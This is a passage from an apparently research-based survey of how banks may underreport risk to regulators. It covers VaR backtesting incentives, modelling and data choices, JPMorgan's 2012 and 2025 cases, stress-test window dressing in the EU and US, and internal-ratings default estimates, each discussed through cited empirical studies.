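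### More exceptions after capital fell

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks responded to these incentives. They collected VaR figures and exceptions from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, for a total of 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013.

An accurate 99 percent model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks' average of 0.54 was close to this only because risk estimates that were too cautious in quiet years offset estimates that were far too low in the crisis. Banks had 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

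The researchers then compared each bank with itself over time, allowing for events that affected all banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. Under simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to a reported VaR about 20 percent too low. The researchers measured equity as a share of total assets because the regulatory capital ratio depends on reported VaR.

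A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have exceptions on one day in a hundred. Extra exceptions therefore indicate that the reported VaR was too low for the risk the bank took, but they don't show why. Some banks may have had models that performed badly in the crisis, and the same banks may have lost capital in it.

Begley and colleagues used the jump in the penalty to separate these explanations. The fifth exception in a year adds 0.40 to the multiplier and brings closer scrutiny, while the sixth adds only 0.10. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone, so it has reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight can expect to be in the yellow zone whatever it does, so it has less to lose from reporting a low figure. Model quality should not differ sharply between banks with three exceptions and banks with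 four.

Banks below the threshold averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and banks above it averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 below the threshold and 2.48 above it. Low equity was also associated with a larger increase in exceptions above the threshold than below it.

These results support the incentive explanation, but only 24 observations are above the threshold. Past exceptions can predict future ones even if banks aren't responding to incentives, because a model that reacts slowly to rising volatility will produce repeated exceptions. However, the researchers found no meaningful results when they moved the threshold to other points, which counts against this alternative.

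Most of the evidence comes from one crisis. Begley and colleagues found no statistically significant link between equity and exceptions when they left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and kept their controls for differences between banks and quarters. The link was very strong during the crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Weak banks' reported VaR was therefore least reliable when supervisors most needed to know which banks were weak.

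The VaR-based charge was large enough to matter to the banks. In 2008, it averaged $1.67 billion per bank, equal to 4.1 percent of the bank's highest-quality capital and to about half its yearly dividend. The link between low equity and exceptions was also stronger at banks with larger trading businesses, which had more capital to save.

### The choice of model and data

Banks can lower their reported VaR through ordinary modelling choices. Begley and colleagues found marginally significant evidence that VaR responded less to past stock market volatility when a bank had less equity. Such banks may have used their discretion to keep volatility estimates low.

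In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used the public reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to study three decisions that the rules left to banks.

A bank must first choose how to generate possible losses. Historical simulation applies the price changes of past days to the bank's current positions. Monte Carlo simulation uses past data to estimate how prices move, then draws random scenarios, including some that have never occurred. The bank must also choose whether to calculate its ten-day VaR directly or to multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten. It can also use more than the minimum of one year of past data.

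| Choice | Reported VaR | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation instead of other methods | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Scaling up a one-day figure instead of calculating ten days directly | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| More than one year of data | 50% higher | 38% more |

The results for the first two choices are consistent, since a higher VaR should produce fewer exceptions. The result for the length of the data is harder to interpret because only one bank changed the length it used. The estimate therefore compares different banks, and some of the 50 percent may reflect what those banks traded. The extra exceptions came mainly from 2008 and 2009, when older data from calm years made risk look lower than it was.

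None of the three choices had an economically significant effect on the chance of a penalty. The banks averaged 0.35 exceptions a quarter, or 1.4 a year, so most had room for several more before reaching five. In the normal example above, underreporting VaR by 10 percent raises the expected number of exceptions only from 2.5 to 4.5 a year. A bank can therefore choose a method that lowers its VaR by 10 percent, justify it on reasonable technical grounds, and usually stay in the green zone.

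Banks with little equity were about 30 percent less likely to make the conservative choices. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the journal version of the study, also finds that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk to the regulator. This makes it harder to argue that they chose the softer method because their portfolios were safer.

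Supervisory approval may have limited the practice. Mariathasan and colleagues identified 252 larger model changes that needed approval, and about 60 percent of them lowered the capital requirement. Banks with little equity were less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. The researchers infer that supervisors kept weak banks from adopting looser models. This assumes that weak banks applied for looser models more often than others, and the data don't include rejected applications.

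### Unrelated income in the test

A bank can also pass a backtest by changing which profits and losses it compares with VaR. VaR covers only the positions the bank held at the end of the previous day, but the bank's actual trading result also includes fees, commissions and profits from trades made during the day. If the bank loses 25 million euros on its positions and earns 6 million in fees, it records a loss of 19 million. The backtest then counts no breach of a 20 million euro VaR, even though the positions lost more than that.

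The Basel Committee warned in 1996 that fee income could hide problems with a model. It urged banks to develop tests based on unchanged positions, but did not require them to use only those tests. When US regulators proposed excluding such income in 2006, most leading banks agreed the change made sense but objected that it would be extremely burdensome.

*The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010) examined the annual reports of the world's largest commercial banks from 2005 to 2008. Less than 6 percent of the banks said they tested their models on clean data, which excludes fees and profits from trading during the day. Banks that used clean data averaged 6.12 exceptions a year, compared with 2.14 for banks that included both fees and intraday profits. Among banks that used clean data, 23.5 percent of models fell outside the green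 zone, compared with 10.8 percent among banks that included both.

The averages imply multipliers of 3.5 and 3, so clean data would raise an average bank's VaR-based charge by about 17 percent. This figure is rough because the two groups contain different banks, but the difference in exceptions persisted when the researchers controlled for bank size, trading activity, country and year.

Extra income does not always help a bank pass. Fees are steady and reduce recorded losses, but trading during the day makes results more volatile and can create new exceptions. The Spanish bank La Caixa published its results both with clean data and with the extra income. In 2007, it had eight exceptions with clean data and three with the extra income. In 2008, it had five and nine.

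To isolate the effect of fees, Frésard and colleagues simulated a bank with an accurate model. Adding fee income that averaged a tenth of the daily standard deviation raised the bank's chance of being in the green zone from 89.2 to 95.8 percent. Modest fees can therefore compensate for a VaR that is somewhat too low. Fees may also explain part of banks' apparent caution in quiet years, when they had almost no exceptions.

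*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) studied 19 banks from 2002 to 2016 and found that penalties made a bank only slightly more likely to adopt a model with a higher capital requirement. The new models tended to perform worse.

### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives. According to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The bank temporarily raised the limits, and at the end of the month it introduced a new VaR model that roughly halved the office's reported risk.

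The office's reported VaR fell by about half although the office had not cut its positions, and it later enlarged them. JPMorgan returned to the earlier model in May. Its own review found that staff had run the new model in spreadsheets and that a formula error had lowered the estimated volatility. The trades cost the bank about $6.2 billion, as Begley and colleagues note.

The immediate pressure here came from an internal limit rather than the capital multiplier, but both depend on reported VaR. The case also shows a weakness in counting exceptions across a whole bank, since gains elsewhere can cancel one office's losses. With normal returns, a halved VaR would produce an exception on about one day in eight, so a separate backtest of this office should have exposed the problem within months. The 1996 rules recommended separate tests of trading units as extra evidence but did not base the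 penalty on them.

### Stricter tests for each trading desk

The current international standard requires a separate test of each trading desk. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a desk loses the right to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level. The bank must then use the standardised approach for all of that desk's positions. The 1996 rules left the most serious consequence to the supervisor's judgement, but it is now automatic for individual desks.

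The standard also closes several of the gaps that researchers found:

- Banks must exclude fees and commissions from the results they use in the test.
- They must count exceptions both for actual results and for the results that unchanged positions would have produced, and the higher count applies.
- A day with missing data counts as an exception.
- The desk-level VaR must give equal weight to the most recent 12 months of data, so a bank cannot choose a more convenient period for this test.

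A second test, called profit and loss attribution, checks whether the risk model includes what drives a desk's results. The bank revalues the same positions with its risk model and with the system it uses to report profits, and compares the two series over 250 days. The desk can no longer use the model if the rank correlation between the series is below 0.70 or if their distributions differ too much. The test can reveal a risk missing from the model, but it does not check the volatility forecast, because both calculations use price changes that have already happened.

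The desk limits leave room for moderate underreporting. If a desk with normally distributed results reports a VaR 25 percent too low, it has only about a one-in-five chance of having more than 12 exceptions in a year. If it reports half the true figure, it is almost certain to exceed the limit. The new test would therefore catch an error as large as JPMorgan's in 2012, but often miss smaller differences from modelling choices.

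For the bank as a whole, the multiplier now runs from 1.50 to 2.00. Basel III halved the additions for exceptions, which Sizova argues weakened the incentive to report honestly. It also halved the starting multiplier, so five exceptions still raise the charge by 13 percent and ten by a third. The larger change, set out by BIS, is that capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The backtest still counts exceptions to VaR, so it measures how often losses pass a threshold but not how far they go beyond it.

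### JPMorgan's penalty in 2025

In the second quarter of 2025, the backtest raised JPMorgan's capital requirement. The bank's multiplier rose from 3 to 3.5 after its sixth exception in nine months, under US rules that still used the 1996 multipliers. Risk.net reported in *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* that this was the first increase above the minimum since the third quarter of 2022.

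The bank could not use fee income to avoid the penalty because its backtest excludes fees, commissions and trading during the day, according to its regulatory report for June (JPMorgan Chase, 2025). The trade publication Global Trading reported in *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* that the two exceptions counted even though the bank earned an average of $139 million a day from trading that quarter. People familiar with the bank told the publication that the penalty followed automatically from the number of exceptions.

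The penalty was small for a bank of this size. The multiplier applies to both average VaR ($211 million) and average stressed VaR ($441 million), which is based on data from a past crisis. Raising the multiplier by 0.5 therefore required about $326 million of extra capital. Risk.net's headline figure of $4.1 billion in additional risk-weighted assets is that amount multiplied by 12.5. The extra capital was about 4 percent of the bank's total market-risk requirement and about 0.1 percent of its $303 billion of Tier 1 capital.

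An accurate model would produce six or more exceptions in about 4 percent of years even if market conditions stayed the same, so JPMorgan's six do not prove that it understated its risk. Its model also relied on only 12 months of past data, so it could easily lag behind a rise in volatility. Bankers blamed the market turmoil that followed new US tariffs in April 2025. But four of the six exceptions came earlier, two in the last quarter of 2024 and two in the first quarter of 2025, as Risk.net had reported in *JP Morgan’s VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1*. In the worst of them, the bank lost more than two and a half times its reported VaR in a day.

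## Did banks change their books or models to pass stress tests?

Some European banks made their balance sheets look safer just before a stress test. Ahead of the EU tests of 2021 and 2023, the banks that later did worst raised their capital ratios by about 2 percentage points, and the increase faded during the tests. The evidence that banks also adjusted their loss models to suit each test's scenario is more disputed.

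Stress tests have no actual outcome to be checked against, so researchers look for gaming indirectly. They compare tested banks with untested ones around the date of a test, or estimate what a bank's old model would have produced in a new scenario.

### Who runs the models

The EU's European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates a stress test of the largest banks every two years and gives them all the same method and scenarios. Each bank uses its own models to project its losses and capital over three years, under a baseline forecast and an adverse scenario. The bank starts from its balance sheet on 31 December of the previous year and must assume that it replaces every maturing loan with a similar one.

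Supervisors then check the projections against their own models and other banks' results. A bank must revise or justify any figure that differs too much from these benchmarks (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025, *Gaming the Test?*). The stress test result affects how much extra capital supervisors expect the bank to hold.

In the United States, banks submit detailed data on their assets, and the Federal Reserve projects the losses by applying the same model to every bank. *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat) points out that two banks with the same capital and assets therefore get the same result. US banks have also run tests with their own models, but these stayed confidential and served mainly to show how well the banks managed risk.

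A European bank can therefore improve its result by changing either its model or its holdings on 31 December. An American bank can change only its holdings, though it may learn which assets the Federal Reserve's model treats harshly. (How much of that model the Federal Reserve should publish is a dispute of its own.)

Even a brief change in holdings can affect the whole European projection. For example, a bank with 18 billion euros of capital and 100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 18 percent. If it loses 5 billion in the adverse scenario, its ratio falls to 13 percent. If it first cuts its risk-weighted assets to 95 billion in December, the same loss leaves it at 13.7 percent. The test uses the smaller balance sheet for all three years, even if the bank buys the assets back in January.

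### Capital ratios rose in December

Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), used confidential supervisory data to look for such temporary changes. They studied 79 banks in the 2021 test and 95 in the 2023 test, and matched each with a similar bank that was not tested. They then compared how the two groups changed from quarter to quarter, allowing for different trends across countries.

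The main outcome was the CET1 ratio, which is common equity, the strictest form of capital, divided by risk-weighted assets. Between September and December of the year before the test, this ratio rose by 0.2 percentage points more at tested banks than at the others. The average hides a large difference between banks:

| Result in the test | Change in CET1 ratio beforehand |
|---|---|
| Worst quarter of banks | About 2 percentage points higher |
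| Best quarter of banks | No significant change |
| All tested banks | 0.2 percentage points higher |

The worst-scoring banks started raising their capital ratios about two quarters before the test. They reduced their risk-weighted assets by about 5 percent and did not raise new capital. At the sample's average ratio of 18 percent, that reduction would add just under 1 point, which is only about half of the estimated 2-point increase at a typical bank. The estimate may therefore be somewhat high.

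Two further results suggest that banks were preparing for the test. Barbieri and colleagues found that the rise in capital ratios exceeded the usual year-end adjustments, and the rise soon reversed. Tested banks also let their liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the withdrawals it might face in a month of stress, fall by about 30 percent. The EU test concentrates on capital, so a bank could weaken its liquidity with little effect on its result.

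The banks that prepared most still scored worst. Many of them had reason to expect a poor result, since half of the banks in the worst quarter in 2021 were there again in 2023. Banks that had done badly in the previous test also raised their ratios by up to 2 points before the next one. The researchers add that the test evidently still identified weak banks despite their efforts. The scoring method is also part of the explanation, because the score measures how far the ratio falls in the scenario. In the example above, reducing risk-weighted assets raises the final ratio but also increases the fall from 5 points to 5.3.

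One weakness of the comparison is that the tested banks were typically about 20 times the size of their matches. Matching could not fix this because the largest banks have to take the test, which left no equally large banks to use as controls. The two groups' earlier trends were also only just similar enough to pass the usual statistical check, even after the researchers moved the start of the effect back to December.

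### Securities returned, but risky loans did not

A surprise inspection provides a cleaner comparison. On 23 October 2013, the ECB announced that it would review the assets of 130 large banks before becoming their supervisor. The review covered balance sheets as of 31 December, about ten weeks later, and supplied the starting figures for the 2014 stress test. Bank share prices fell on the news, which suggests investors had not expected it.

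*Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) compares the 25 German banks under review with the 25 largest German banks outside it. It tracks each bank's holdings of individual bonds monthly and its larger business loans quarterly.

Between the announcement and the end of the year, reviewed banks shifted towards bonds rated AA- or better. Their holdings of these bonds rose by about 3.5 percent relative to riskier ones, beyond any such shift at other banks. The effect was several times larger for the riskiest group, lower-rated bonds with long maturities. Reviewed banks also increased their lending to safer firms by about 2.6 percent relative to riskier firms.

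Ordinary year-end behaviour cannot explain this shift, because Abbassi and colleagues found no similar one at the end of 2012 or 2014, when no review or stress test had a reporting date. They did find one at the end of 2015, the reporting date for the 2016 stress test.

Banks sold many of the riskier bonds to investment funds, which moved the risk outside bank supervision. The funds most likely to buy them already owned bonds issued by the reviewed banks, so they stood to lose if forced sales weakened those banks.

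From July 2014, after the review ended, the reviewed banks bought risky bonds again, and their mix of bonds returned to what it was before the announcement. Banks with trading experience went further and held a smaller share of safe bonds than they had before it. But the shift in lending remained. A bank can buy a bond in a day, but it can lend to a risky firm only when one applies, and it then has to assess and monitor the borrower.

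The researchers estimate that, relative to the other banks, reviewed banks shifted about 12 billion euros towards safe bonds and 41 billion towards safer borrowers. The shift in loans, more than three quarters of the total, outlasted the review. The response was therefore not all window dressing, but a supervisor who looked only at the bonds in December would have underestimated how much risk the banks normally took.

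The lasting part also hurt risky firms that had relied on the reviewed banks. They did not find enough credit elsewhere, and their sales and employment were lower for more than three years. This was true even of highly productive risky firms, so the review reduced the banks' credit risk but also discouraged some loans to good businesses.

### Did banks fit their models to the scenario?

Changes to a model are harder to see than changes in holdings, because banks do not publish their models. But they must publish the loss rates they project in the EU test, by country, type of loan, scenario and year. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) used these rates to estimate the models of 50 banks that took part in both the 2014 and 2016 tests. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, but the figures below come from the 2018 working paper.

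For each type of loan and each test, the two Federal Reserve economists estimated the following relation (in words):

```
log( loss rate / (1 − loss rate) )
    = bank's general level + bank's sensitivity × country factor

country factor = a × GDP growth + b × unemployment + c × inflation
```

The weights a, b and c differ between countries but are the same for all banks. The general level and the sensitivity differ between banks. These numbers make up a bank's estimated model. The expression on the left keeps the predicted loss rate between 0 and 100 percent.

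A bank's projected losses can change between tests because the scenario, the bank's loans or its model changed. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated a model for each year, so they could change one of these and hold the other two constant. The table shows the total losses for all 50 banks in the adverse scenario.

| Models | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
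| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

Each year's models produced lower losses in that year's test than the other year's models would have. In the 2014 test, the 2016 models would have produced much higher losses than the old ones, so they were not generally more lenient.

With the 2014 models, the new scenario would have lowered total losses by 7 billion euros, and the change in loans would have lowered them by another 9 billion. Switching to the 2016 models lowered them by a further 58 billion.

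The researchers found the same pattern in individual banks. When the new scenario alone would have raised a bank's losses by 10 percent, changes to the bank's model typically lowered them by about 13 percent. This estimate accounts for changes in how risky the bank's loans were. The relation was stronger in countries where the bank did more of its lending, where a lower loss rate would reduce its total losses most.

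On average, model changes that the riskiness of the loans could not explain reduced a bank's projected losses by 1.7 percent of its CET1 capital. For the ten banks that benefited most, the average reduction was 15 percent of CET1 capital, which would equal 1.8 percentage points for a bank with a CET1 ratio of 12 percent. Banks that used the internal ratings-based approach for more of their loans tended to have larger reductions, perhaps because their models gave them more choices.

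Investors' reactions offer some support. In the two days after the EBA published the 2016 results, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had lowered projected losses more. The cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also tended to rise, which suggests investors didn't think the banks had become safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements, which benefit shareholders but leave creditors with less protection. However, the result for shares rests on only 32 banks, and the result for debt is statistically weak.

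### Objections from inside the ECB

Christoffer Kok, who worked in the ECB's stress test modelling division, questioned in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away* whether the method recovers the banks' real models. He could check the findings against data that the public does not have.

The published losses already include corrections from supervisors, so a change between tests may not be the bank's doing, as Niepmann and Stebunovs acknowledge. Kok therefore repeated the analysis with the projections that banks first submitted, before supervisors had challenged them. If supervisors had caused the pattern, it should have disappeared from these projections. In two of four versions it was clear and stronger than in the final results, and in the other two it had the same direction but could have arisen by chance. This supports the claim that the banks themselves adjusted their models.

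A second check, unlike the first, mostly failed to support the pattern. Kok reasoned that a bank trying to suit a scenario would change how sensitive its losses are to the economy, while its general level of losses might change for innocent reasons, such as a different default rate at the start of the test. He therefore counted only changes in sensitivity as model changes. The pattern still appeared weakly with the original three economic variables, but it disappeared or reversed in five versions with other variables, such as property prices or bond spreads.

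Kok also warned that the estimated models are not independent of the change in scenario. In the study's definitions, the measure of how much the new scenario hurts a bank depends on the losses its 2014 model would have produced in the 2016 scenario. The measure of how much the bank's model change helped subtracts almost the same figure. If the researchers overestimate those losses, the bank appears both to face a harsher scenario and to have made a more favourable model change. Some of the relation between the two measures could therefore come from estimation error.

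The totals in the table have a similar problem. The researchers fitted each model to one year's test, and its errors grow when they apply it to another year's. Predicted loss rates can rise many times over but cannot fall below zero, so large errors tend to push total losses up. This bias would make each year's models look best suited to their own test even if no bank had adjusted anything.

Kok sympathised with the finding of strategic behaviour but doubted that the evidence allowed strong conclusions. His doubt seems justified about the size of the effect. The results from first submissions and the concentration in large portfolios make it likely that some banks adjusted their models, but the 58 billion euro figure depends too much on the method to be a reliable measure of gaming.

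### Were the projections accurate?

The technique of estimating banks' models from published stress-test results came from Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), whose *Backtesting European Stress Tests* reached a more favourable conclusion. They estimated models from the 2014 test, applied them to European countries' actual growth, inflation and unemployment in 2014 and 2015, and compared the predicted losses with the losses banks reported.

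The predictions were right on average, and they explained 43 percent of the variation in how far banks' losses departed from the baseline forecast in 2014 and 21 percent in 2015. Philippon and colleagues found no sign that large or government-owned banks had received gentler treatment, or that the scenarios favoured countries with weak banking systems.

In countries with weaker banking systems, however, banks' actual losses tended to exceed their estimates by more than elsewhere, most clearly in Italy. The 2011 test was also much less informative than the 2014 test, and its baseline projections were too optimistic. National supervisors and the EBA led the checks in 2011, while the ECB was responsible for them in 2014.

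These results do not rule out models tailored to a stress scenario. European economies grew slightly faster in 2014 and 2015 than the baseline forecast, so the comparison tested the models in ordinary conditions, not in a severe recession. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the 2016 models explained 50 percent of the variation in actual losses from 2013 to 2016, about the same as the 48 percent explained by the 2014 models. A bank's model could therefore predict losses well in normal years and still understate them in the one scenario that affects the bank's capital.

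### Closer questioning and lower risk

Supervisors' questions during the EU test appear to have led banks to reduce risk. Kok, Müller and colleagues found in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (2023) that banks in the 2016 test afterwards reduced their credit risk relative to banks that did not take part. They measured scrutiny by the number of exchanges between a bank and its supervisors during the test, how long these lasted and how much they could change the result. Banks that faced more intrusive scrutiny reduced their risk more.

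Higher capital charges and publishing results did not have an effect similar to that of supervisors' scrutiny. Scrutiny worked only at banks with a strong risk-management culture, so supervisors could not rely on it to correct banks that managed risk badly.

Preliminary results from this research, which Kok presented in his discussion, showed fewer new defaults at tested banks. A bank cannot reduce new defaults merely by changing a model. Reported probabilities of default also fell, though this was statistically clear in only one of two comparisons. A fall in reported risk alone would prove little, because banks' own estimates of default risk can be too low.

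Consistent with this, Niepmann and Stebunovs found that the accuracy of the estimated models improved more between 2014 and 2016 at banks with little capital to spare. They suggest that supervisors may have examined these banks' stress-test models more closely. In the studies of risk weights and value-at-risk, by contrast, weakly capitalised banks had the least reliable figures.

According to PwC's *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025*, the EBA's draft method has since centralised the projection of net interest income, which banks used to do themselves. Net interest income is the difference between what a bank earns on its loans and what it pays for its funding. The EBA did not adopt a more fundamental redesign it had put forward for discussion in 2020.

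### American banks grew more alike

A bank cannot change the Federal Reserve's model, but it can move towards assets that do better under it. Barbieri and colleagues cite earlier research by Cornett and others that found US banks also managed their capital ratios around the Fed's tests. Bräuning and Fillat studied slower changes, using data on almost all large business loans at the tested banks.

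The similarity of two banks was measured by comparing the shares of their lending that went to each industry, region and credit rating. After the tests under the Dodd-Frank Act began in 2011, the average similarity between tested banks' portfolios rose by more than 5 percent, while the portfolios of large untested banks hardly changed on this measure. Banks that did badly in a test tended to have unusual portfolios beforehand, and afterwards their portfolios became more like those of banks that had done well.

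Banks with poor stress test results changed their books mainly by cutting the loans that contributed most to their projected losses. Bräuning and Fillat separated this from a fall in demand by comparing banks that lent to the same firm. The banks with poor results cut their lending to that firm by more than the others did. These banks did not lend more in the categories that performed well in the test. Investment grew 14 percentage points less at a firm that borrowed only from these banks than at a similar firm that borrowed from none of them.

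This response is not necessarily gaming, because cutting the loans that do badly in the scenario makes the bank safer, as the Federal Reserve intended, if those loans really are riskier in a recession. The tested banks also spread their lending more evenly across industries and regions, but they all did so in a similar way, so their combined lending became more concentrated. Bräuning and Fillat warn that this could build up a shared risk that the single severe scenario used for all banks does not capture.

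In Europe, Barbieri and colleagues found that tested banks' portfolios became less similar, relative to those of untested banks, by about 1 percent before the 2021 and 2023 tests and about 2 percent during and after them. They suggest that banks' use of their own models, and supervisors' separate questions to each bank, may keep portfolios from converging. With no common model to aim at, each bank reduced risk in its own way. The two studies cover different years and assets, so test design may not be the only reason their results differ.

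## How much of the underreporting was deliberate?

Incentives explain part of the underreporting, but nobody has measured how much of that part was deliberate. By a rough calculation, the incentive to save capital accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of the 34.7 billion euro shortfall that Behn and colleagues estimated. Banks reported lower default risk where a low estimate saved capital, a pattern that honest mistakes do not easily produce. Behn and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, from German data, but do not accuse the banks of fraud.

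### Five routes to a low estimate

A bank can end up reporting too little risk in at least five ways, and each should leave a different trace.

| Route | What happens | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| False inputs | Staff enter figures they know to be wrong | Inputs that contradict the borrower's accounts, or a sudden fall in an existing borrower's PD when it begins to set capital |
| Omitted judgement | Staff leave out unfavourable things they know about a borrower | Correct inputs but low PDs, with interest rates that reflect the missing information |
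| Choice among permitted models | The bank picks an acceptable method that gives a lower figure | A shift in the estimates for a whole portfolio when the new model starts |
| Shift in lending | The bank lends more to borrowers whose risk its model understates | Stable PDs for existing borrowers, but more defaults than predicted on new loans |
| Honest error | The bank has too little data, or conditions change | Errors unrelated to what the bank gains from a low estimate |

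Of the ways to underreport risk, only entering false inputs requires somebody to lie. A model that predicts company defaults relies mainly on the borrower's accounts, but it can also use judgements about the firm's management or competitive position. If a loan officer hears that a borrower is about to lose its main customer and does not record it, every number in the model can still be true. The officer may also override the model's result, but if officers do this often, the supervisor may ask the bank to revise the model.

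A bank can shift its lending without any dishonesty. After adopting IRB, it can offer its best terms to companies that its model rates as safe. Some of those ratings are wrong, so the new loans include a disproportionate share of companies whose risk the model underestimates.

### Existing borrowers and new loans

Behn and colleagues first looked for the source of the low estimates by following borrowers whose loans moved from the standardised approach to IRB between 2008 and 2012. Banks seldom update a PD unless they make a new loan, so the researchers counted a borrower as having switched only after its bank had lent it more under IRB. If staff were cutting PDs to save capital, the estimates should have dropped at that point.

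The same bank's estimates for the same borrower showed no statistically significant change over time. The measured change ranged from a fall of about 2 percent to a rise of about 5 percent, depending on the controls. The sample of 7,685 observations is large enough to rule out a fall close to the 22 to 29 percent gap between IRB loans and waiting loans to the same firm.

The second test compared IRB loans that banks made in the year before the reform took effect in 2007 with those they made in the year after. For each group, the researchers subtracted the reported PDs from the actual default rate. PDs on the newer loans underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs on the older loans in 2009, and by about 1 point more in 2010. In 2010, PDs on the older loans were only 0.08 points too low on average.

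As a check, Behn and colleagues ran the same comparison on loans still under the standardised approach and found no significant difference between the two years of lending. The result is precise enough to rule out a difference as large as the one on IRB loans in 2010, but not in 2009.

Few firms took out new loans both before and after the reform, so the two groups contain different borrowers, and banks may have lent to weaker companies in 2007 than in 2006. But a PD is supposed to reflect how weak a company is, and a general decline in borrower quality should have affected the standardised loans too.

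These results are evidence against widespread false inputs for existing borrowers and against a simple switch to a more lenient model, which would have lowered PDs for both existing and new borrowers. Omitted judgement and a shift in lending fit the results better, because a bank decides whom to lend to, and what to record about them, mainly when it makes a new loan.

Behn and colleagues point out that a general cut in the estimated default probabilities of existing loans would have attracted the supervisor's attention, so underreporting was greatest for new loans, where it was hardest to detect. Banks may have chosen new loans for that reason, or they may have had more discretion over them.

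The researchers say their paper is not about fraud or explicit manipulation. Supervisors had approved the models, and the credit register records the final default probabilities but not the inputs or the reasons behind them. In the researchers' account, the reform changed what banks gained from a rating, and models that had worked well became less accurate. They compare this to Goodhart's law.

### Did the banks know?

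Interest rates are the main evidence that banks underreported risk deliberately. Banks charged the same firm more on IRB loans, even though they reported those loans as safer. If a bank had believed its low PD, it would have had no obvious reason to charge more. The staff who priced the loans seem to have known about risks that the PDs left out.

The higher rates are also evidence against an innocent explanation for the errors on new loans, the winner's curse. Suppose five banks honestly assess a company, and the most optimistic one wins the loan by offering the best terms. The credit register then records only the winner's PD, so estimates on new loans are too low even if the five banks were right on average. A bank that won this way should charge less than its rivals, but IRB lenders charged more. Behn and colleagues accept that some of this unconscious selection may still have occurred.

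Alternatively, the rules may have kept banks from reporting what they knew. A bank can change an interest rate at once, but it needs permission to change an approved model. If this rigidity caused the errors, banks with more discretion should have reported risk more accurately. The German results for advanced IRB, though tentative, suggest that they reported it less accurately.

Banks might also charge more for loans that tend to default together in a recession, even if their average probability of default is the same. If two portfolios have the same average default rate, the one whose defaults cluster in bad years should have fewer defaults in good years. German IRB loans defaulted more often than waiting loans in all five years, including the recovery, so clustering is unlikely to explain their higher interest rates.

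The evidence that banks knew they were underreporting risk is still only moderately strong. The interest rates are estimates from a small sample. Even if they are right, different people may have set the rates and produced the PDs, so a bank could have had the information without anyone deciding to hide it.

The ECB's later review of bank assets, in 2013, provides weak evidence that IRB banks understated their problems. After the review, 25 German banks had to increase their provisions for losses on corporate loans by about 3 billion euros. Banks with more of their lending under IRB tended to need larger increases, but the correlation was only 0.33.

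### Too few defaults to learn from

Scarce data could make honest estimates badly wrong, especially for very safe companies. Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, said in 2014 that default risk was hard to assess in portfolios with few defaults. Loss given default (LGD) is even harder to estimate, because only defaulted loans provide data on it.

In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013), Federal Reserve economists Firestone and Rezende examined both estimates at nine large US banks. They used a May 2011 survey of 659 syndicated loans, each held by at least two of the banks. The median PD was 0.36 percent. When two banks rated the same loan, their PDs were within 0.17 percentage points of each other about half the time, but more than 1 point apart in over a tenth of cases.

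Most of these differences had no consistent direction. Only three banks reported PDs that were systematically higher or lower than the median bank's, while seven reported LGDs that were. The lowest bank's LGD estimates averaged about 13 percentage points below the median bank's, and the highest bank's averaged about 17 points above, so the highest bank would need about twice as much capital as the lowest for the same loans.

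Firestone and Rezende give several legitimate reasons for such a gap. Banks differ in how they collect troubled loans, so their true losses on the same loan can differ. They also discount later repayments at different interest rates, and some exclude very small loans, which often have high loss rates, from their data. Banks can check their PDs against default rates that rating agencies have long published, but benchmarks for LGD were scarce.

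The banks in this sample also had little incentive to underreport risk. All nine were in or approaching a trial period in which the older rules still set their capital, and none had approval to leave it. Banks that reported low probabilities of default (PDs) were no more likely than others to report low losses given default (LGDs). Even a twofold difference in required capital is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of gaming.

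Scarce data explains the German pattern less well, because it should produce errors in both directions. Banks moved the portfolios with the most data to IRB first, yet the IRB estimates were the ones that were too low. A lack of defaults also doesn't explain why a bank with little capital would rate the same firm as safer than a better-capitalised bank does.

### Recessions and long-run averages

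The German data begin in a severe recession, when an honest long-run estimate would also have been too low. Some banks smooth their PDs over the business cycle, while others adjust them quickly as conditions change, so two banks can report different PDs for the same company in the same quarter without either being biased.

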